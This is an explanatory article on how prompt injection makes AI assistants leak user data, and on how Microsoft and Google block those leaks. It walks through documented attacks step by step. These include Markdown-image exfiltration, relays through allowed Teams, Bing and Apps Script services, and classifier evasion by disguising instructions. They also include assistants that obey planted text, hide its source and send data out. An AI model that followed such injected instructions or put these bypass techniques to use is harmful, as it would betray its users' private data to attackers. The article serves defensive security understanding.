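# How AI assistant vendors stop prompt injection from leaking user data, and how their fixes differ

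## How an assistant can be made to send private data out

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Claude answer questions and carry out tasks with a large language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives. Many of them now read their users' email, files and calendars, and most read web pages and documents that strangers wrote. Some of that outside text contains instructions, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. One of its most widely reported consequences is data exfiltration, in which private data reaches an attacker through something the assistant outputs or requests. Since 2023, vendors have been closing these routes by blocking images, checking links, restricting requests to trusted domains, asking the user first or switching features off.

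### Instructions inside content

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In the early demonstrations, users mostly attacked their own chatbot sessions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker without access to the assistant can plant text where the assistant will probably retrieve it, for example on a web page they have pushed up the search rankings, in an email, or in a code repository. They named this indirect prompt injection and found that Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot, followed instructions on a page even when a human reader could not see them.

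Developers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database engine which part of a query is data, because the engine will then never run that part as a command. Language models have no equivalent, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The application joins the user's request and the outside text into one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as developers can fix SQL injection.

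### From a summary request to an attacker's log

Suppose that Dana asks her assistant to summarise this morning's email. One message, from a stranger, looks like a newsletter, but it also contains a paragraph in white type on a white background. That paragraph tells the assistant to look up the office door code in Dana's other messages and to end its answer with a picture whose address includes the code. If the model complies, the leak goes like this:

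1. The model writes a perfectly good summary and adds an image to the end of it. It writes the image in Markdown, the plain-text formatting that chat applications turn into headings, links and images. The address has roughly the form `attackers-server/logo.png?note=4471`. Everything after the question mark is the query string, which websites ordinarily use for things like search terms. Here it holds the door code.
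2. The chat page converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages. The image becomes an HTML image tag with that address as its source.
3. Dana's browser meets the image tag and requests the picture from the attacker's server, as it would for a picture on any page. Dana does not have to click anything.
4. The attacker's server writes the requested address to its log, query string included, and the attacker reads the code there.

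The browser and the server both behave normally throughout the attack. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, which is normally harmless. Microsoft notes that an attacker can also have the data encoded and placed in the path of the address or in a subdomain instead of the query string, so a filter that looks for readable secrets after the question mark would miss many leaks.

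Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, demonstrated the image trick on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. A script on a web page added hidden instructions to any text a visitor copied, and the visitor then pasted both into ChatGPT. Samoilenko reports in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* that the instructions made ChatGPT add a transparent one-pixel image to its answer, with data from the chat in the image's address. They could also make ChatGPT add such an image to every later answer, so that each new question the user typed went to his server too.

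He reported that ChatGPT's output varied between runs and that the same instructions sometimes failed. He could easily extract the user's earlier prompts, or code that ChatGPT had just corrected, but found it very difficult to extract passwords. He advised OpenAI to stop showing Markdown images in answers. On 14 April, Willison (2023) drew attention to the demonstration in a short note with the same title, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. According to a later update to the note, OpenAI began mitigating the problem in December.

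SecurityWeek reported that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as Embrace The Red, had found the same flaw independently. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, he dates Samoilenko's discovery to the end of March and his own to a few days later. He also tried it on Bing Chat, using instructions on a web page instead of a poisoned clipboard. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a single user comment or advertisement was enough to send out other text from the same page, and he could delay the image until two turns into the conversation.

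### The outbound channels

An image is one example of an outbound channel, which is any route by which an assistant's output causes a request or message to leave. Channels differ in which machine sends the request and whether the user has to act. Researchers call a leak zero-click if the user does nothing and one-click if the user must click a link.

| Channel | What sends the request | What the user does |
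|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | The user's browser or app | Nothing |
| Link in the answer | The user's browser | Clicks once |
| Link preview in a messaging app | Usually the messaging service | Nothing |
| Page fetch by the assistant | The vendor's server, or the machine the agent runs on | Nothing |
| Tool call (sending an email, writing to a repository) | The connected service | Nothing, unless the product asks for approval |

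Most of the early cases involve images. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, lists eleven products in which he found the flaw, from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Discord. Links usually need a click to leak data, but Markdown lets the visible text of a link differ from its address, so a user who reads "click here" does not see what the address contains. Amazon responded by no longer rendering links in its Q for Business assistant. The security company PromptArmor points out that a messaging app that previews links can leak data without a click, because the preview makes the same kind of request.

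When an assistant fetches a page itself, the request bypasses the user's browser and all the protections the browser enforces. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how little of this a user would notice. They built an agent (an assistant that calls tools on its own) around Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and asked it to summarise a page each time. Instructions in the malicious page told the agent to make a web request containing a secret. The secret leaked in about 89% of 480 runs, and 95% of the successful attacks got past safety checks that look only at the agent's output. Splitting the secret across several requests reduced the amount leaked in each by 73%, which was enough to defeat simple leak filters.

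The 89% figure can't be assumed to apply to commercial assistants, because the model was small, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) was minimal, and the researchers had put the secret directly in its input. The finding about visibility is more likely to apply, because with any model, a request sent through a tool need not appear in the final answer.

Tool calls are the most varied channel. An assistant that can send email can send the data to the attacker, and one that can write to a public code repository can publish it there. Microsoft also describes a covert channel, which works even when the call contains nothing private. If an attacker can observe from outside whether the assistant called a certain tool, the assistant can leak one bit of information by calling it or not.

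### Why vendors cut the way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. An assistant with all of these can leak, and taking away any one of them prevents the leak. Private data is hard to give up, because access to it is often the reason for having the assistant. Untrusted content arrives by so many routes that a product which reads email or the web can hardly exclude it. The outward route is Willison's usual candidate for removal, and vendors have mostly agreed with him. Of the seventeen cases he lists between April 2023 and June 2025, he says that vendors fixed almost all promptly, usually by closing the route out. ("Promptly" is generous to ChatGPT, given the eight months or so between Samoilenko's demonstration and OpenAI's first mitigation.)

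Vendors train their models to ignore injected text, which helps but doesn't stop every attack. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses. But the same article reproduces a 2025 attack email, written as a colleague's follow-up about restructuring paperwork, that worked in half of OpenAI's tests. Filters that scan incoming text for injections usually miss messages like this, which contain no telltale phrase. To catch one, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

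Whether a model refuses also depends on how the attacker words the request. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs against the coding tool Cursor. Models often refuse to steal access keys, so the researchers asked for a "rotten apple" instead and described an apple in a way that matched the key. Willison calls blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works.

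OpenAI is more hopeful about the long run and expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee does, but its engineers don't rely on that. They borrow an older idea from software security, that an attack needs a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that does damage in the wrong context. Because they assume some manipulation will succeed, they put limits on the sink.

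Blocking the ways an assistant can send data out addresses little besides data theft. It doesn't stop the injection itself, so a hijacked assistant can still give its user a false summary or recommend a fraudulent phone number.

### How the blocks work

Microsoft layers deterministic and probabilistic defences. A deterministic defence is a rule in ordinary code that always blocks a given route, whatever the model writes. A probabilistic defence, such as a trained classifier or a warning in the system prompt, makes an attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where it can use them, but nobody has yet found a deterministic way to detect an injection, so these rules mostly block the routes by which data could leave. Each rule covers only the route it was written for, so one that always blocks outside images doesn't stop data from leaving through links.

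**Sanitizers.** A sanitizer is code that removes or rewrites images, links and HTML in the model's output before display. In Dana's case, it would process the model's Markdown so that no image tag reached her browser. Google's sanitizer for Gemini, for example, does not render images with external addresses. A sanitizer may not protect every version of an assistant, because the website, phone app and desktop program may each have their own display code. Rehberger notes that the image flaw often turns up in mobile and desktop applications as well as on the web.

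A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the domains from which the browser may load images and other resources. If the model's answer contains an image from any other domain, the browser does not request it, so the query string in the image's URL never leaves the user's machine. This works even when a sanitizer has missed an oddly written image. After Rehberger reported the Bing Chat flaw, Microsoft introduced a policy that allowed images from only four Bing domains, and his earlier attacks stopped working. An image policy restricts only what the page loads by itself, so it does not stop a user from clicking a link or the vendor's own server from fetching a URL.

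**Domain allowlists.** A domain allowlist permits requests to listed domains and blocks all others. The list in a CSP is one example, and vendors also apply allowlists to links, page fetches and tools. An allowlist prevents leaks only if attackers can't use any of the listed sites to collect data. Willison has recorded leaks through a listed domain whose registration had lapsed, and through a listed Google domain that also hosts forms that store data included in a URL.

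An attacker can get around a list of trusted domains with an **open redirect**, an address on a trusted domain that forwards the request to any other address. Many legitimate sites have redirects, for instance to count clicks. The attacker has the model write an address that starts at the trusted site, names the attacker's server as the next destination, and includes the private data. The request passes the check because its first domain is trusted, and the trusted site then forwards it to the attacker's server, which logs the data. OpenAI gives this as one reason why a list of well-known sites isn't enough. The remedy is to check every address the request is forwarded to. A browser enforcing a CSP does this for images, but code that checks the address only once, before the request is sent, covers only the first domain.

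Vendors have combined these parts in quite different ways, and four questions bring out the differences in each case:

- Which channels does the fix cover? Removing images leaves links, and removing both leaves page fetches and tools.
- Who or what decides that a destination is safe? It may be a list that the vendor keeps, a record of where the address came from, an independent index of the public web, or the user, through a confirmation prompt (a dialog that makes the user approve an action or a link before it proceeds).
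- What legitimate use does it break? A block on outside images also removes the photograph or chart that the user asked for. Strict link rules have a less obvious cost: OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms train people to click through the warnings without thinking.
- What can still get out? Sometimes the answer is a whole channel that the vendor left open, and sometimes it is a few characters at a time through a destination that the rule permits.

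## Microsoft Copilot: image blocking and link removal

### Bing Chat and the Azure AI Playground

Microsoft made its first such fix to Bing Chat, which later became Copilot. Rehberger reported the image leak on 8 April 2023. His timeline on Embrace The Red dates the fix to 15 June 2023, the day Microsoft notified him, though a later post of his gives May. He could see one part of the fix from outside, a policy that limited images to four Bing domains. Microsoft could hardly have banned images altogether, because Bing Chat also generated pictures on request and the page had to load them.

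Rehberger didn't know the full details of the fix. He attributed the failure of his old attacks partly to the policy, but he also noticed that Bing Chat seemed to have blocklisted his test domain. If so, the blocklist alone might have stopped his retests, which makes them weaker evidence that the policy worked. The policy's four permitted domains included www.bing.com, Bing's main site, which does much more than serve images. Three years later, researchers used a service on that domain to extract data from Microsoft's business assistant.

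In July 2023 Rehberger reported the image flaw in the Azure AI Playground, a page where developers try out models. He rated it medium severity because the playground could not yet pull in outside content by itself, so a user would have had to paste in the poisoned text. Microsoft finished the fix on 13 September. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* reports that, as far as Rehberger could tell, Microsoft now inserts a space between the brackets of any Markdown image, so the text no longer matches the pattern for an image and the page shows it as plain text.

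The Bing Chat policy checks where a request is going, however the model wrote the image. The playground's fix instead looks for a pattern of characters and breaks it. This is simple and needs no list of domains, but it catches only the patterns its programmer thought of. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant Microsoft sells to organisations, combined a text filter with a policy on destinations, and attackers have since found ways past each.

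### Microsoft's layers

In July 2025 Microsoft described its defences as a sequence of prevention, detection and what it calls impact mitigation.

Microsoft's prevention starts with the system prompt and adds a technique called Spotlighting, which makes outside text look different from the user's request. The application can put a randomised marker before and after the outside text, insert a special character between all its words, or encode it in a scheme the model can decode. In each case, the system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text. Developers have to weigh how hard each variant is to build, how many injections it stops and how much it interferes with the model's task.

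Microsoft detects injections with Prompt Shields, a classifier that it trained on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. When Prompt Shields flags a text, the application has to block it or take another defensive step, and the organisation's security staff can see the alert alongside their other incidents. Prevention and detection are both probabilistic, and Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past them. It compares the rest of its design to software protections against memory errors, which make the underlying bug much harder to exploit without removing it.

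Copilot works with the user's own permissions, so an organisation can reduce what an injection could reach by labelling sensitive files and barring Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft uses fixed rules to restrict the channels that could carry data out. It cites Rehberger's image report as the origin of one rule and writes that it took similar steps against "the generation of certain untrusted links", without specifying which. Where a fixed rule would not work, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. In Outlook, for example, Copilot drafts a message and the user has to send it.

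Microsoft counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as data exfiltration. Even a leak doesn't always qualify, since Microsoft declined to treat one in its code editor VS Code as a vulnerability. When it accepts a report, Microsoft says it fixes the reported case and also looks for variants. The flaws that researchers found in Copilot from 2025 onwards are a fairly direct test of whether it does.

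### EchoLeak

Before Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question, it searches their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats and gives the model whatever seems relevant. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can add text to what it searches by emailing one of them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email was enough to make Copilot leak data. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack.

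For the attack to work, Copilot's search first had to retrieve the email. Such systems often split a long text into pieces and pick those closest in meaning to the question. Aim Labs therefore sent one long email that repeated its instructions under headings about ordinary office matters, such as onboarding and leave. An employee only had to ask Copilot about one of these topics, and the search would probably retrieve a piece of the email.

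Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions was meant to stop the email before the model read it. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient, as a colleague might, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia thinks classifiers are weak against injections because good training data is hard to get when an injection can be in any language or tone and on any topic.

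The next defence was a link filter, which removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers but left links to internal pages alone. The filter recognised only the usual Markdown form, in which the address comes straight after the link text. It missed reference-style links, in which the text carries only a label and the address appears on its own line further down. The chat page turned both forms into the same clickable link. Ravia lists other variants that also got through. At this stage the attack still required the employee to click the link.

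The filter also missed reference-style Markdown images. An image would have removed the need for a click, but the browser blocked it because the attacker's server was not on the list of allowed image sources in Copilot's Content Security Policy.

To get further, the researchers had to find a permitted address that would pass the data on. The policy, which Ravia prints, had about thirty distinct entries, compared with the four Rehberger saw in Bing Chat. Several were wildcards that covered every subdomain of SharePoint, Bing or Teams. Open redirects didn't work because the browser enforces the policy, so the researchers looked for a listed service that would fetch an outside address itself. A SharePoint feature for embedding content worked, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service that fetches content for link previews worked for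 anyone.

The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed. The image's address contained a second address with the employee's data in it. The Teams server, which the policy does not restrict, then requested that second address from the attacker's server, sending the attacker the data. The email also included a request not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not name it as a source.

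*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began working on a fix in April 2025, deployed it on its own servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs publicly disclosed the flaw. Customers did not have to install anything, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. The exact changes are less clear. The paper mentions that Copilot now removes reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that the patches "reportedly" added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

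Those options would explain why two accounts from the discoverers disagree. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, while the questions and answers on Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page state that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Both can be right if the setting arrived with the fix. An assistant that ignores external emails can't summarise a message from a customer, though.

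Ravia argues that the attack's distinguishing feature was that text from outside the organisation directed the model to data inside it, which he calls an LLM scope violation. A defence based on this idea would track where each piece of text came from and limit what it could influence. Microsoft has worked on one such defence, FIDES, which uses methods from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that labels data and uses those labels to restrict where it can go. In July 2025 Microsoft still listed FIDES under research.

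### Reprompt and CoSnitch

Two flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, involved no image and no link in the answer. The security company Varonis found both.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that used a convenience feature in Copilot. A Copilot link can include a question, which Copilot used to run as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore put instructions into a genuine Microsoft link and send it to someone. One click on the link was enough to give those instructions access to the victim's data.

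The attack sent data out through Copilot's ability to fetch web pages, which had two safeguards. Copilot usually required a reason before it opened an address, so Varonis presented the request as a puzzle about identifying a bird. Copilot also removed sensitive data from outgoing addresses, but only on the first request, which Varonis suspects was a choice made for speed. The attack's instructions told Copilot to make every request twice and compare the results. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the address on the first attempt but left it in on the second.

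Varonis then had its server answer each request with new instructions. It used separate replies to ask for the user's location, everything Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of the last conversation. The exchange continued after the victim closed the tab. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what data the attack would take.

Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026, according to the security news site BeyondMachines. Varonis does not describe the patch, and only advises vendors in general to make sure that safeguards persist across repeated actions. It says the flaw affected only the Personal version of Copilot. However, the database entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-24307, names Microsoft 365 Copilot, as trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* points out.

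Data could still leak through the page fetch by another route. Varonis reported a second flaw in December 2025, before Microsoft had patched Reprompt, and Microsoft released patches for the second flaw on 18 August 2026. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that a question in a link now only filled in the input box, and the user still had to press Enter. The researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. While explaining the protections, Copilot named an undocumented setting that made links do so.

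The prompt could make Copilot search any account the user had connected, such as Gmail, and then "summarise" a web page whose address contained the result. In one demonstration, the address contained the sender of the user's latest email. Varonis also suggests encoding the data first to get past filters that look for readable secrets in outgoing addresses.

### SearchLeak

The business version had its own one-click flaw, which Varonis disclosed on 15 June 2026. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how a question in a link to the Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise search page again ran as a prompt. This time the data left through an image, and two protections had to fail for the attack to work.

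Microsoft's sanitizer put any HTML in an answer inside a code block, so that the browser would display the tags as text. But chat assistants stream their answers, showing each part as the model writes it, and Microsoft's code added the code block only when the answer was complete. Until then, the browser treated the HTML as ordinary page content, so it had already requested any image in the answer by the time the sanitizer acted.

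The Content Security Policy still applied, and it allowed images from any Bing subdomain. Bing's search-by-picture feature takes the address of an image, and Bing's servers fetch the image to analyse it. The researchers had Copilot write an image address that pointed to this feature and named a picture on their own server, with the subject line of one of the victim's emails in the picture's path. The subject line alone is often useful to an attacker, because many services put login codes there.

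This attack uses the same relay as EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. The policy that Ravia reproduced in 2025 already included every Bing subdomain, so a review of which listed services fetch outside addresses on request should have found Bing's search by image. Microsoft evidently did not complete such a review or did not act on it, which is hard to reconcile with its promise to look for variants. Varonis now recommends this review to every organisation that keeps such a list, and tells vendors to sanitise an answer as the page displays it instead of afterwards.

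Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, so customers did not need to act, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. The Hacker News's *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports lower numerical scores on the industry's ten-point scale, 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

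### Copilot Cowork and the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out longer tasks across Microsoft 365 with the user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks before taking sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Cowork sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user, and that the user had no setting to change this.

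The exception for messages to the user could leak data because Outlook and Teams loaded outside images in these messages. An injected instruction could make Cowork send the user a message containing an image with private data in its address. When the user opened the message, loading the image sent that data to an outside server. Any filters and policies protecting Copilot's own page could not prevent this, because the image never appeared there. Cowork's activity log showed that it had sent a message, but not what the message contained.

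PromptArmor used the flaw to take whole files. Cowork can obtain pre-authenticated download links, which let anyone download a file without logging in, and the leaked image addresses contained these links. The attack's instructions took up 5 of the 81 lines in a skill file, which a user uploads to teach the agent a task. The victim asked for a review of the week's work, and the attack succeeded in all five trials. It also succeeded when PromptArmor chose Claude Opus 4.7, a more advanced model at the time than the one Cowork might otherwise have picked. That model searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. Five trials of one attack can't establish a success rate, but they show that relying on the model to refuse isn't enough.

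PromptArmor describes this as a design risk and published it to warn users, though it reported a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox to Microsoft privately. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, noted the publication on 26 May 2026. PromptArmor reports no fix from Microsoft. As a workaround, it suggests that administrators block downloads from SharePoint sites or of files with a given label. This stops Cowork from obtaining the links, but it also stops employees from downloading, printing or syncing the files, or opening them in Word and Excel, so few organisations would want it for more than their most sensitive documents. Blocking downloads protects only the files, and a message to oneself could still leak the text of an email.

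The obvious fixes would be to ask for approval regardless of the recipient, or to stop loading outside images in messages that an agent wrote. Blocking the images seems better because it would have little downside, while users who had to approve many notes to themselves would soon stop reading them.

### ReLeak

In 2026, the EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts and found three more zero-click vulnerabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It published them as ReLeak on 3 December (Infosecurity Magazine, *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). In each attack, an email contained instructions that Microsoft's classifier missed. Copilot refused a blunt command but complied when the researchers framed it as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft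 Copilot* (2026).

One route used a Markdown image that made Bing fetch an address on the attacker's server. Another bypassed the chat page. Copilot wrote the data into a link inside a document and saved the document to the user's storage, where a Microsoft background service that processes stored files visited the link. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the data could leave after the conversation had ended. The third route used the sandbox where Copilot runs code. The researchers found ways around its restrictions on outgoing traffic.

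Microsoft patched all of these flaws between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The researchers had reported them between 29 July and 20 August, within about ten weeks of the SearchLeak disclosure. Bing could still relay an image in a Copilot answer, despite whatever Microsoft changed in June. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this was the same Bing feature.

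### What better link filters could and could not do

The table sets out when researchers reported each flaw, when Microsoft fixed it, and which machine made the request that finally reached the attacker.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | What contacted the attacker's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | The user's browser |
| Azure AI Playground | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | The user's browser |
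| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | A Teams server |
| Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | Copilot's page fetch |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | Copilot's page fetch |
| SearchLeak | Before June 2026 | By 15 June 2026 | A Bing server |
| Copilot Cowork | Public on 26 May 2026 | None reported by PromptArmor | The user's Outlook or Teams |
| ReLeak, image | July–August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | A Bing server |
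| ReLeak, document | July–August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | A file-processing service |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | July–August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | The code sandbox |

EchoLeak shows a weakness of filters that search a model's text for links. Such a filter needs a rule for every link format the chat page accepts, because an attacker can use any format it misses. Adding a rule for reference-style links blocks the format EchoLeak used, but the filter remains vulnerable to any other format without a rule.

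The filter is more reliable if it works on HTML tags. Whatever form the model uses, the page has to turn it into the same HTML tag with a single address in it, so the filter has one thing to look for instead of a growing list of forms. SearchLeak adds that the filter must process each part of the answer before the browser receives it.

Even a filter that caught every link would have to decide which addresses to let through. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Bing version of ReLeak, the browser's request went to a Microsoft domain. Copilot's link filter was meant to remove outside addresses and keep internal ones, so it might well have kept these even if it had recognised them. It had no rule about what the service at an address does. trackr.live recommends approving an address by its path and owner as well as its domain, and refusing any service, even an approved one, that fetches another address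 named in the request. Microsoft runs many services that fetch outside addresses for previews, image search or file scanning, so researchers will probably find more that can relay data to an attacker.

The destination policy has nonetheless done more than the text filters. In the Microsoft 365 chat attacks, the researchers could never load an image directly from their own server, the way Rehberger had in Bing Chat. They had to find a Microsoft service to relay the data, and for a while Aim Labs' best option was the SharePoint feature that required the victim to accept an invitation. Microsoft can also fix such a relay itself, for every customer at once.

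A link filter cannot stop Reprompt or CoSnitch, because neither attack needed a link in Copilot's answer. Copilot wrote an address and fetched it on Microsoft's side. Microsoft's safeguard was to check the address for sensitive data, which does not settle whether the assistant should fetch an address it wrote itself.

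## Google Gemini: checking where each link came from

Google's rule is that its assistant Gemini should show a web address only if the address came from somewhere other than the model's own writing. A leak in 2023, when Google relied on a list of permitted domains, most clearly shows the need for this rule.

### The Bard leak

In September 2023, Google had just given Bard (now Gemini) extensions that could read a user's Gmail, Drive and Docs. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger soon confirmed that Bard followed instructions planted in YouTube videos and Google Docs. Anyone can share a Google Doc with another person, so an attacker could put such instructions within Bard's reach without the victim's consent. Rehberger worked on the attack with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, first author of the 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection.

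Bard turned Markdown images into HTML, as ChatGPT did, but Google's Content Security Policy stopped the browser from loading an image from Rehberger's server. The policy allowed every subdomain of google.com and googleusercontent.com, however, and those domains host Apps Script, a Google service on which users publish small programs. Rehberger wrote a script that saved everything after the question mark in a request's address to his own Google Doc, and he found a setting that let the script accept requests from people who had not logged in. He then had Bard write an image address that pointed to the script, and the browser sent the request because the address was on an allowed Google domain.

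Bard was harder to steer than the other chatbots Rehberger had attacked. It needed several worked examples in the poisoned document before it put the data in the right place, and he succeeded on the tenth try. In the final version of the attack, Bard copied the first 20 words of the conversation into the image address.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023. A month later he asked about it because he wanted to show it at a conference, and Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem. It was unclear how the fix worked. Google had not changed the policy and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger suspected that a new filter kept data out of the addresses. If he was right, Google had begun to check the whole address as well as the domain.

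Google Colab, a service for writing and running code in the browser with its own Gemini assistant, had the same image leak, which Google fixed separately. According to Embrace The Red, Colab took a milder measure for links, sending each click through a google.com page that asks the user to confirm the destination. In testing, links to Google's own domains skipped this page. Rehberger's demonstration linked straight to a Google Meet call, which a scammer might use. If the exemption also covers Apps Script, a script like the one in the Bard attack would receive a user's data after one click, with no warning.

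### Images removed, links checked against a blocklist

By June 2025, Google had a stricter rule for images. In *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published two days after the public disclosure of EchoLeak, Google concludes that the EchoLeak method does not apply to Gemini because the sanitizer does not render images with external addresses.

That conclusion depends on what "external" means, which Google does not define in the post. EchoLeak's image address pointed to a Microsoft service that passed the data on, and the Bard attack used a Google domain. The Bard image would have passed a sanitizer that treated every Google domain as internal, but not one that allowed only a small set of image servers.

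Links are harder to remove wholesale because users often need them, so Google checks them against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying phishing and malware sites. If a user asks Gemini to summarise an email thread containing a link Google considers unsafe, the summary shows "suspicious link removed" in its place. Google supplements these output rules with probabilistic defences. Classifiers detect injected instructions in mail and files and discard the affected content, and extra instructions around the outside text tell the model to stay with the user's task. Gemini also asks users to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.

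Safe Browsing was built to detect malware and phishing sites, not links that leak data. Checkmarx, a software security company, points out that Safe Browsing does not catch newly registered domains. Suppose an attacker registered a domain yesterday and set up an ordinary web server that returns a blank page and logs each request. Google would find no malware or fake login page on the site, and no victim would have reported it yet. The harm comes from the text that the model adds to the URL after the question mark, which does not exist until the attack happens. If Google does eventually list the domain, the attacker can register another for a few dollars.

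A reputation check also works poorly against loggers hosted on legitimate services. Google could hardly list the whole Apps Script domain as dangerous because one user had published a logger there.

### The provenance check

Google sets out a different kind of rule in *Mitigating URL-based Exfiltration in Gemini*, a post on Bug Hunters, its site for security researchers. It is a URL provenance check, which permits an address only if it came from a source other than the model's own writing. Such a check needs no opinion about whether a site is trustworthy, and it does not have to recognise private data. It works in roughly this order:

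1. Google divides the text that Gemini handles by whether the model could have rewritten it. Search results, emails and the user's own message reach the model with their wording already fixed. The model's answer is open to rewriting, and so is the output of code execution, the feature that lets Gemini write a program and run it.
2. When Gemini produces an answer, the check takes each address in the answer and compares it with the addresses in the fixed sources.
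3. An address that appears in one of those sources passes. An address that appears only in the model's text, or in the output of code the model wrote, fails.

Code execution has to count as rewritable because otherwise attackers could easily get round the rule. Injected instructions could have the model write a one-line program that joins an attacker's address to a secret and prints the result. The model could then quote the printed address as if it had found it. The same applies to any tool that returns what the model put into it. If Gemini can save text to a document and read it back later, an address in that document is no more trustworthy than one the model writes directly.

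Suppose Dana asks Gemini when the city museum opens. Gemini's answer links to `city-museum/hours`, and the check allows the link because that address appears in a search result. Now suppose hidden text on one of the pages tells Gemini to add the user's name to any link it gives, and Gemini writes `city-museum/hours?visitor=dana`. The check rejects this link because no search result, email or message from Dana contains that address, even though the domain and page are the same and the site is not suspicious.

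The outcome would be the same if Gemini had encoded the name first, because the encoded version wouldn't appear in any source either. This is an advantage over Copilot Personal's safeguard, which looked for sensitive data in outgoing addresses. The rule also removes most of the value of open redirects and relays to attackers. For example, it would have rejected the Bing address in SearchLeak because Copilot composed that address during the attack, and nobody would have needed to know that Bing's image search fetches outside addresses.

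The comparison has to cover every form an address can take on the page, so Google's post deals with images, the various link formats and raw HTML. Even with a good rule, a check that missed one of these forms would fail as Microsoft's link filter did in EchoLeak.

### Exceptions, and what strict matching costs

A strict comparison would reject many harmless links, and Google makes exceptions for corrected typos and well-known sites. For example, if a user types an address with two letters swapped, Gemini's corrected version won't exactly match any source. Gemini may also know the government's website for renewing a passport without searching for it.

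Each exception lets the model write something itself, so the more narrowly Google draws it, the less it can leak. If a rule allowed any single character in a known address to differ, an attacker could use that character to carry one letter of a secret. An exception for a well-known site is almost harmless if it covers only the home page, since every user would get the same address. If it covered any address on the domain, it would bring back the weakness that Rehberger exploited in Bard, because many well-known sites host programs and forms that strangers control.

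Strict matching also rules out links that the model builds for a good reason, such as a map link with the user's start and destination filled in. That link is supposed to contain the user's data, but a check based only on where a URL came from can't distinguish it from a leak.

The rule also does not protect against a dangerous link that the attacker wrote in full beforehand. A phishing address in an email counts as coming from the email, so it passes the comparison. Safe Browsing is better suited to that case, because a phishing page has content that Google can detect. The rule covers what the model adds to an address, so the two checks complement each other.

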